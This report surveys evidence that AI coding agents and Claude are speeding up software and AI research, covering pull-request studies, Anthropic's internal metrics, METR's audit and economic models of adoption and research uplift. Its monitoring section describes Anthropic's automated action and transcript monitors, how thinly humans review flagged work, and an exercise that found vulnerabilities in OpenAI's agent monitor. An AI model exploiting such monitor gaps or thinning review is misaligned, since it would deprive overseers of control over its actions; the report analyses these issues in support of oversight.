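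The company with the doubling target labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. The labelled share rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026, less than a year after the company set its target. Automatic tuning had not come close to that after seven years. Coding agents probably spread faster because developers can try them without reorganising their work. An agent edits files in the developer's own repository and produces an ordinary pull request. Even so, 113 of the 564 developers who were active for at least three months never used either of the company's two main AI tools, though some may have left before the tools arrived.

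### How much of the doubling came from AI

He et al. had records of 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of that increase, because the company had also told everyone to produce more.

To separate the two, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared it with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 to 30 pull requests a month after starting, while the coworkers go from 20 to 22. The developer's output would have risen by 10% anyway, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36. Developers started at different times, so anything that affected the whole company in a given month cancels out.

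On this basis, AI multiplied a typical developer's output by about 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. In a month-by-month version of the analysis, the multiplier grew with experience, from about 1.5 after three months to 2 after nine. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Estimates of the average gain since adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and one of the lower estimates is compatible with no effect. The methods behind the lower estimates count the company's steep rise in early 2026 as an effect of the time period instead of AI, so they probably understate a gain that grows with use.

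The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features per developer rose 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times. The rise in bug fixes is harder to interpret, because the records do not show whether developers were fixing old bugs or bugs in new AI-written code.

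Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only an estimated 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down developers who worked on mature projects. Older repositories also use older programming languages and tools, so age itself may not be the cause of the difference.

The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. By the end, this came to about $19 per pull request, more than ten times the starting figure but still very little compared with a programmer's pay. The company set no limit on this spending, it had many new repositories, and its management pushed hard for AI, so He et al. treat its results as an upper bound on what companies in general achieved.

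### Who checked the extra code

The company's total output grew faster than output per developer, and much faster than the number of people who reviewed it.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
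| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without it. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and almost all of the extra reviewing consisted of approvals without comment.

In terms of the delegation rule, the company cut c, the checking time per change, and accepted any additional errors that got through. So far, reversals and later fixes have not become more common, perhaps because the lost reviews had caught few serious faults. But reversals are a crude measure of quality. They don't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet, or code that works today but will be hard to change in two years.

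AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, compared five agents with human programmers and found that every agent's changes went through review faster on average, although four of the five agents' changes drew more comments. The two results can both be right, because programmers may give agents simpler jobs, as the paper suggests for OpenAI's Codex, the fastest of the five. Comparing changes by the same author removes some of that difference.

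Thin review also occurs in public repositories. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research showing that many agent-written pull requests there receive no human review, and that people often steer the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. It also reports that when people do review AI-generated code, it goes through more rounds of review than human-written code. Verification therefore still adds friction, but it no longer stops people from using the tool, since they decide afterwards how much to check.

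### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

AI companies are well placed to adopt AI agents because their staff know the tools well and get new models first. Anthropic has published more about its internal use than most of its competitors have.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level = 1 | 8 in the second quarter of 2026 |
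| Most open-ended coding sessions that succeeded | 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026 | About 26% in August 2026 |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. "Merged" means the code became part of the company's codebase, so the first row excludes code that people threw away. The share rose from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen months after the release of Claude Code.

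Tokenfeed, a site that covers AI news, reported that Anthropic's leadership put Claude's share above 90% when scripts and experimental work are included. This figure and the lower one cover the same period, so the difference comes from what Anthropic counted, not from growth.

Anthropic acknowledges that the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026) calculates that it still implies that researchers' output more than doubled. Anthropic does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have less reason to pad their code. But when code takes less effort to write, people also write it for less important purposes. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed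 four years. The fixes were a real improvement, but they did not save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

Google's figure is lower than Anthropic's. Chan and colleagues cite its parent company, Alphabet, as reporting in 2026 that AI generates 50% of new code there. The two companies may not count the same things. A company can count autocomplete suggestions that a programmer accepted, or only code that an agent wrote by itself, and this choice can change the percentage substantially. The two figures are therefore weak evidence about which company has automated more.

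### What it means for Claude to lead

Coding is only part of AI research, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates how much of each task AI does on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI does the work without any human involvement. Between these levels, AI moves from assisting people to collaborating with them to leading the work. At AL4, AI completes most of the task after a person gives a general instruction, and the person supervises.

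The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at its number:

1. Anthropic sampled work records, messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out the work in each category and how much of it AI does.
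4. A separate Claude model used these findings to assign a level.

Claude led about 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. No category reached full autonomy.

The method's obvious weakness is that Claude models both collect the evidence and judge it. Using a separate model as the judge prevents the first from grading its own answer, but the two may share misconceptions, such as taking an engineer's brief approval as a sign that Claude did all the thinking. The result also depends on how much weight each category gets. A simple count would treat fixing a training run that costs millions the same as tidying up a chart. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably more reliable than either figure alone, because a constant bias would affect both. But the rise would be misleading if newer Claude models also judged more generously.

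Even a perfect rating would measure who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If Claude leads a task that used to take a person ten minutes a week, the index rises but research hardly speeds up.

People at Anthropic still mostly choose what to work on. Of Chan and colleagues' four stages of AI research, Claude is strongest at designing and running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic found large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals. To measure progress on smaller choices, it took 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April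 2026. If the judging was fair, newer models would have avoided more of these mistakes. The result does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher went wrong.

In an April 2026 demonstration, Claude agents worked on a problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and, as with AlphaEvolve, provided a way to score the results. The agents then designed every experiment themselves. They recovered 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents used 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

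### Reviewing and monitoring Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says human review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, but does not say this has already happened. Even so, Anthropic now uses an automated Claude reviewer to check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can go in.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. That is useful, because skilled engineers had already missed these bugs. But the test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer raises, and the number of false alarms largely determined whether Coverity's customers kept reading their bug reports. It also doesn't show how well Claude finds mistakes in code written by Claude, since Anthropic describes the bugs in the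 test as ones that its engineers had missed in their own code. A model that misunderstands a requirement when writing code may misunderstand it again when checking that code.

Anthropic also uses AI to watch what its agents do. In August 2026 its agents took more than a billion actions, and a monitor that checks actions in advance blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which staff see only the 50 or so with the highest priority. This may work well, but that depends almost entirely on whether the automated checks rank the worst cases highest.

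Such monitors can also have gaps. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents in July. A count of blocked or flagged actions leaves out any that the monitor did not detect.

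### METR's assessment of the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an outside audit of AI research automation. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

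METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The researchers compared how fast this version had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before then.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
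| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year. Overall, METR judges that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The drop to 1.4 is the most important qualification. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than the figures suggested, in which case the company has accelerated less than it seems. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

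Benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, on which AI systems do best, and METR is unsure how closely progress on these tasks tracks wider usefulness. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. At 80%, AI would contribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, and without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace.

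New research ideas can also speed up progress without any help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models cannot fully explain METR's finding, because they first appeared in 2024 and METR's earlier period already includes much of the progress they brought. But Epoch AI's result shows that a new method can accelerate the same kind of trend, and benchmark scores do not show whether a person or an AI system thought of the method.

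METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, the acceleration has come from people and AI working together. That would mean a company can get large gains from agents long before they can work unsupervised, and that the remaining frictions at Anthropic have slowed the benefits less than sceptics expected. The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

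Progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so to double the overall pace, AI must raise researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the increase must be roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw nothing obvious that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further in the coming year. That is striking because many companies have found that AI helps them write code faster than people can review it. The finding is also one of the hardest to assess, because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Readers can't tell whether METR examined code review, or how close the company came to running short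 of computing power for experiments.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR reports that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models, and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe.

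Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important claims. METR's openness is a reason to give that judgement weight. It disclosed facts that could count against it, including that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer during the period, and that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. But an outsider who wanted to dispute the figure of 80% would have no evidence to use. Halfway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

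In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly have passed that mark. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but someone who read only that could have imagined a much smaller number.

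The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy gives special weight to a doubling of progress caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

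### What the records leave out

Usage records are far stronger evidence that people have adopted a tool than of what the tool achieved. The study by He and colleagues counted pull requests but did not measure what the added code accomplished. Causes can also be hard to establish. A study they cite followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers and found that they produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. AI may have caused the increase, or engineers may use AI most in weeks when they have a lot of code to write. A log of AI use and pull requests would look the same in either case.

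It is hard to compare people who have AI with people who don't at Anthropic, because almost everyone there has it. METR had the same problem in its trial when developers refused to work without AI. As adoption approaches 100%, usage records describe current work more fully but provide less evidence of what would have happened without AI.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as without AI, on the same kinds of projects. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work, think and hold meetings four times as fast, which is one natural reading of the claim. Cotra reports that by November staff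 were informally estimating the gain at about twelve times.

In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey of the company's staff for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic used the survey in that report to argue that its model could not yet automate research. Weak surveys can therefore mislead in either direction, and a company can use them to reassure people about its model as easily as to excite them.

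Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for AI research automation, including the staff surveys and trials just described. Their list is a good guide to the information outsiders still lack. The three measurements that Anthropic introduced in September cover how much of the work AI does, how the company oversees its agents and how it divides computing power, but not how researchers spend their time. Data on this would show whether the hours saved on coding go into checking, more experiments or waiting for results, and so whether review is becoming the bottleneck that Anthropic anticipates.

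Another of their metrics is how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, such as whether a model is safe to release. A third would come from retrospectives on oversight, in which a company rechecks finished work for errors that its reviewers missed. Anthropic's test of its automated reviewer on past incidents is a partial example. A fuller one would have experts closely examine a random sample of recent changes written by Claude, including those that never caused an incident. Without this, a low number of known errors could mean either that the code is good or that nobody has looked for errors.

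Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI played a growing part in high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be a stronger warning than either trend alone. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. At the company with the doubling target, the amount of code tripled and the need for oversight grew roughly in line with it, while the number of reviewers grew by half. Automated review filled some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

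Even the measurements that exist can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported how it divided its computing power in one week of July 2026, and noted that safety research usually needs much less than training a leading model. A small share of computing power could therefore support a large safety effort, and the number of researchers in each area would be more informative.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions show, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. A regulator could then compare several companies using the same definitions, whereas METR saw private data from only one company, which decided what the public could read.

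## Economic models of delay and of the work left to people

Anthropic's records show how much code Claude writes, but not how much this speeds up research or how soon other organisations will benefit as much. Estimating either requires an economic model. Economists have long studied why useful technologies spread slowly and how the work people still do by hand limits the gain, and AI forecasters now use their formulas.

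### Hybrid corn and the profit from switching

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing inbred lines and yields more than ordinary seed. Some American farming regions switched to it years before others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each area's use of it:

share of corn that is hybrid in year t = K / (1 + e^(−(a + b × t)))

K is the ceiling at which use levels off, the slope b sets how fast use grows, and a sets the starting date. Use takes about 4.4 / b years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which is a little over four years in a region with a slope of 1 and almost nine in a region with a slope of 0.5.

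Griliches attributed much of the difference between regions to profit. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each area's conditions, and seed companies entered the most profitable markets first, so farmers elsewhere had nothing suitable to buy. Once suitable seed was on sale, farmers switched faster and in larger numbers where they gained more from it. On this account, the late regions were mostly those where switching was less profitable. The delegation rule similarly implies that many researchers were right to ignore tools that would have saved them little time.

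AI systems often need local adaptation too. Brookings describes a cost model of computer vision in which a company adopts a system only if the labour it saves justifies the cost of the final customisation. A general model may be able to do a job years before anyone finds it worthwhile to adapt the model to one small firm's version of that job.

The economic historian Richard Sutch argues instead that the droughts of 1934 and 1936 persuaded many farmers to follow the early adopters of hybrid corn, and that better varieties then kept adoption going. Profit could still be the cause in this account, but farmers had to see the advantage for themselves, and it grew while they waited.

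Griliches was later unhappy with the logistic curve for a related reason. Time is its only explanatory variable, so use rises simply because years pass. He had also explored a version in which adoption depended directly on profitability. The choice between these versions matters a great deal for AI, because a tool that improves quickly becomes profitable for new users quickly.

### Factories that kept their belts

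Profit can also depend on changes that the buyer has not yet made. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity did so little for factories at first. Generating stations were running in London and New York by 1881, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts, so builders stacked the floors around it.

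Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor kept the belts and the building, and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then be single-storey and light, with machines arranged in the order materials moved through them. This required new buildings and new ways of working, which took about a generation.

Developers could start using coding agents without such rebuilding. But a company that triples its code and keeps a review process designed for human output is like a factory that changed its engine but kept its belts. If David's account applies here, the larger gains will come later than the first rise in output, from reorganising how people specify and check work.

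Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how such reorganisation distorts productivity statistics. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around a new technology, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10% because the firm's accounts omit the value of the redesign. When the redesign is finished, the same 100 workers make 120 units a day. The statistics count the whole rise as greater efficiency, although part of it is the return on the redesign. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity growth dips and then rises, like a J.

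In the published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) estimate that counting the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

A team that spends a month building tests and instructions for its agents would show the same early dip, and so would a team that spends the month on a tool that never works. The J-curve therefore explains why a useful technology can look useless at first, but a dip alone is no evidence that gains will follow.

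### Amdahl's law

Once people do use a tool, the work it leaves them limits the gain. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a tool makes a fraction f of it k times faster. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the accelerated part takes f / k, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

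If 80% of the work becomes 10 times faster, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% became instantaneous, the other 20% would take as long as before, so the job could be at most 5 times faster.

Once a tool has made 80% of the work much faster, speeding up the remaining 20% can help more than improving the tool further. Raising k, the tool's speed-up on its share of the work, from 10 to 100 lifts the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping k at 10 and doubling the speed of the other 20% lifts it to 5.6, which is more than an infinitely fast tool could achieve alone. The tool can also add work. If people must spend 10% of the original time checking its output, the overall speed-up at k = 10 falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

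When code takes less effort to produce, researchers write more of it and run analyses they would once have skipped. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this change, because it assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. Economists account for it with production functions, which describe how different inputs combine into output.

### From eight times the code to nearly three times the research

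The simplest common production function is Cobb-Douglas. For a researcher who does two kinds of work, it is

research = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where each quantity is measured relative to its level before AI, and β is the share of time that went into coding then. If β is one half, doubling the code raises research by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. More code always helps, but each extra amount helps less.

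In July 2026, Kwa applied this to Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. Kwa assumed that coding had been half the work and that AI gave no help with the other half. AI would then be worth as much as making every researcher about 2.8 times (8^0.5) as fast at everything.

That is more than the factor of 2 that Amdahl's law allows when half the work stays the same. The difference lies in how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and discussion. A constant-elasticity (CES) function makes this adjustable:

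research = (β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, research needs the inputs in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, it becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at high values the inputs are nearly interchangeable.

Nobody knows σ for AI research, but Kwa found that it hardly matters here. For each value, Kwa worked out how much faster coding must have become to yield eight times the code, if researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

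| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move time away from coding. They could have produced eight times the code only if coding had become enormously faster, and the hours this freed are worth a lot. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same output, and the two effects almost cancel.

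They cancel because output happened to rise about eightfold, which is close to the factor of e² (about 7.4) at which the first-order effect of σ disappears. If code output rose thirtyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.5 for σ = 0.5 and 8.5 for σ = 2. This shortcut will therefore stop working as Anthropic's code output grows, and outsiders will need the missing data on how researchers divide their time.

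The coding share matters much more than σ even now. Cobb-Douglas would give 1.9 if coding had been 30% of the work and 4.3 if it had been 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the middle of what colleagues found reasonable, but is quite uncertain about it.

### Wordy code and code that hardly matters

The calculation treats a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written before AI. If coding is half the work, uplift stays above 2 as long as the real increase in code was more than fourfold. The eightfold figure would therefore have to be at least double the real increase for these objections to bring uplift down to 2.

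AI may use more lines of code than people do for the same task. In METR's first trial, ten developers worked both with and without AI, and wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on the tasks where they could use it. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would reduce an eightfold increase in output per person to 4.4-fold. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise. But researchers who no longer read the code have less reason to keep it short.

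AI may also help least with the code that matters most. Kwa tried a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code far more than high-stakes code, and uplift fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x. Combining this with the correction for wordiness gives 1.8x to 2.1x.

People also use AI for low-value tasks that they would never have done by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies in a project and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The production function already assumes that extra code is worth less and less, so such tasks make the calculation wrong only if people write more of this code than is good for their research. They might, because coding with AI can be fun and developers can misjudge how much time it saves, as they did in METR's first trial.

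Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks a doubling is plausible but gives these objections more weight. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb-Douglas model then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from any single measure.

The 2.8 estimate also errs in the other direction, because AI surely helps with some work besides coding. If it makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate rises to 3.2. Kwa's best guess, after weighing all this, is about 2.5. A doubling of researchers' output seems more likely than not, but the evidence for it consists of one company's count of lines of code and several guesses about the value of those lines.

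### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Researchers who work 2.8 times as fast do not make AI improve 2.8 times as fast, because they also need computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research starts from a simple case. If everyone worked X times faster and had X times as much computing power for experiments, research would go X times faster. When only the people speed up, the gain must be smaller. Greenblatt's guess at the formula is

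pace of AI research = labour speed-up^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45

With the same computing power as before, 2.8 becomes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Kwa stops there, but Greenblatt also accounts for the progress that comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers do not speed up. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Overall progress would then be 2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3, or about 1.5 times as fast.

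Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and they change the answer a good deal:

| Labour exponent | Pace of AI research | Pace of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The formula also assumes that the labour figure represents the same people working faster. Hiring 2.8 times as many people would help much less, because they would have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence. If AI agents are more like extra staff than faster staff, saying that they do the work of a given number of people will exaggerate the acceleration.

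These choices explain much of the disagreement about how close AI companies are to doubling the pace of progress. Kwa estimates that researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research alone. Greenblatt estimates 5.3 times to double the pace of AI progress as a whole, and believes the figure would be about eight in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In spring 2026 Anthropic wrote that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Because its staff had reported a fourfold gain, Greenblatt takes this to mean about 40 times, and doubts that so much would be necessary.

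It is also unrealistic to assume a fixed supply of computing power. Kwa notes that the supply is tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's formula raises the pace of research by a factor of about 1.6 a year with no help from AI. That growth helped drive progress before AI agents existed, so a forecast of total progress should include it, but an estimate of AI's contribution should not.

For larger speed-ups, the main uncertainty is whether extra thinking can replace experiments. The baseline model in Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suggests that labour and computing power are good substitutes, but when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found almost no substitution. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

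Today's figures hardly distinguish between moderate versions of these views. For an uplift of 2.8, Cobb-Douglas gives a research pace of 1.8, and a CES function with σ = 0.5 and the same weights gives 1.6. But if AI multiplied research labour by a thousand, Cobb-Douglas would give a pace of about 45, while the CES function would give 2.2, which is roughly its upper limit. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. A forecast of full automation therefore depends on how the curve behaves in a range that nobody has observed.

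### Lags that stay fixed and lags that shrink

All these calculations begin once people are using the tool. Many growth models leave out the delay before people adopt it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. *GATE* includes some frictions but no adoption lag. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs more, and users can add uncertain investors or displaced workers who never find new jobs.

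With default settings, the model immediately allocates 20% of world output to AI, and *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast in which two economists examine the model, reports that simulated world output grows 23% in 2027. Epoch AI calls the investment result unrealistic and advises against treating the model's numbers as precise predictions.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) adds the missing delay by multiplying the share of tasks AI can do by the share of those that firms have automated. If AI can do 60% of tasks and firms use it for half of those, the effective figure is 30%. The second share follows a logistic curve over time, so a sudden improvement in AI does not speed up adoption. This is the same feature that bothered Griliches.

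Forecasts based on past technologies often make the same assumption. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs matched the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 to that of the IBM personal computer in 1981 and inferred that the productivity gains would arrive around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034. The inference is reasonable if companies need as long to reorganise around AI as they did around the PC, but the forecast would be the same if AI improved twice as fast.

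Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, instead derives the lag from falling costs. The model compares rich countries with poorer ones, where machines cost more to deploy relative to labour. Poorer countries adopt once machine costs have fallen far enough to make up for this:

lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

A tenfold cost disadvantage takes about 3.3 halvings to overcome, so if costs halve every three years, the lag is ten years. In the central scenario, AI eventually adds 16 percentage points to annual growth, and a country that gets this boost ten years late ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had without the delay. If costs halve every 18 months and nothing else changes, the lag is five years and the country ends up with nearly half of that income. It is therefore inconsistent to assume both rapid progress in AI and a constant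 lag, at least where cost is the obstacle.

Some delays have other causes. Latham-Proença warns that high returns may do little to speed adoption where power, skills or machines are scarce, and the formula leaves out the one-off cost of adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that coding assistants became widespread among developers within one to four years, while diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Better AI might shorten the training but would not automatically speed up approval.

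In AI research a lag has a further effect, because researchers have to put each generation of AI to use before it can help them build the next. Suppose a new generation takes 12 months of research, each generation halves the research time for the next, and researchers need three months to put each one to use:

| Generation | Research time | Total with a fixed lag | Total if the lag also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
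| 1 | 12 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.9 months |
| 5 | 0.75 months | 3.75 months | 0.9 months |

The halving is much faster than anything observed, but it makes the difference easy to see. The three-month adoption lag barely matters in the first round, but by the fifth it takes up 80% of the cycle, and no cycle can be shorter than three months. This is Amdahl's law again, with adoption as the part that does not speed up. A forecaster who expects explosive progress has to assume that the lag shrinks too.

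### Whether the gains can feed on themselves

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. It too distinguishes what AI could do from what people use it for.

One estimate uses Epoch AI's capabilities index. With computing power fixed, gaining one point on the index requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. Improvements get harder to find, however. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so gaining the next point at the same pace takes about 15% more research effort. Progress accelerates without added resources if a one-point improvement in AI raises research productivity by more than about 15%. If the gain is smaller, progress slows unless companies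 add people or chips.

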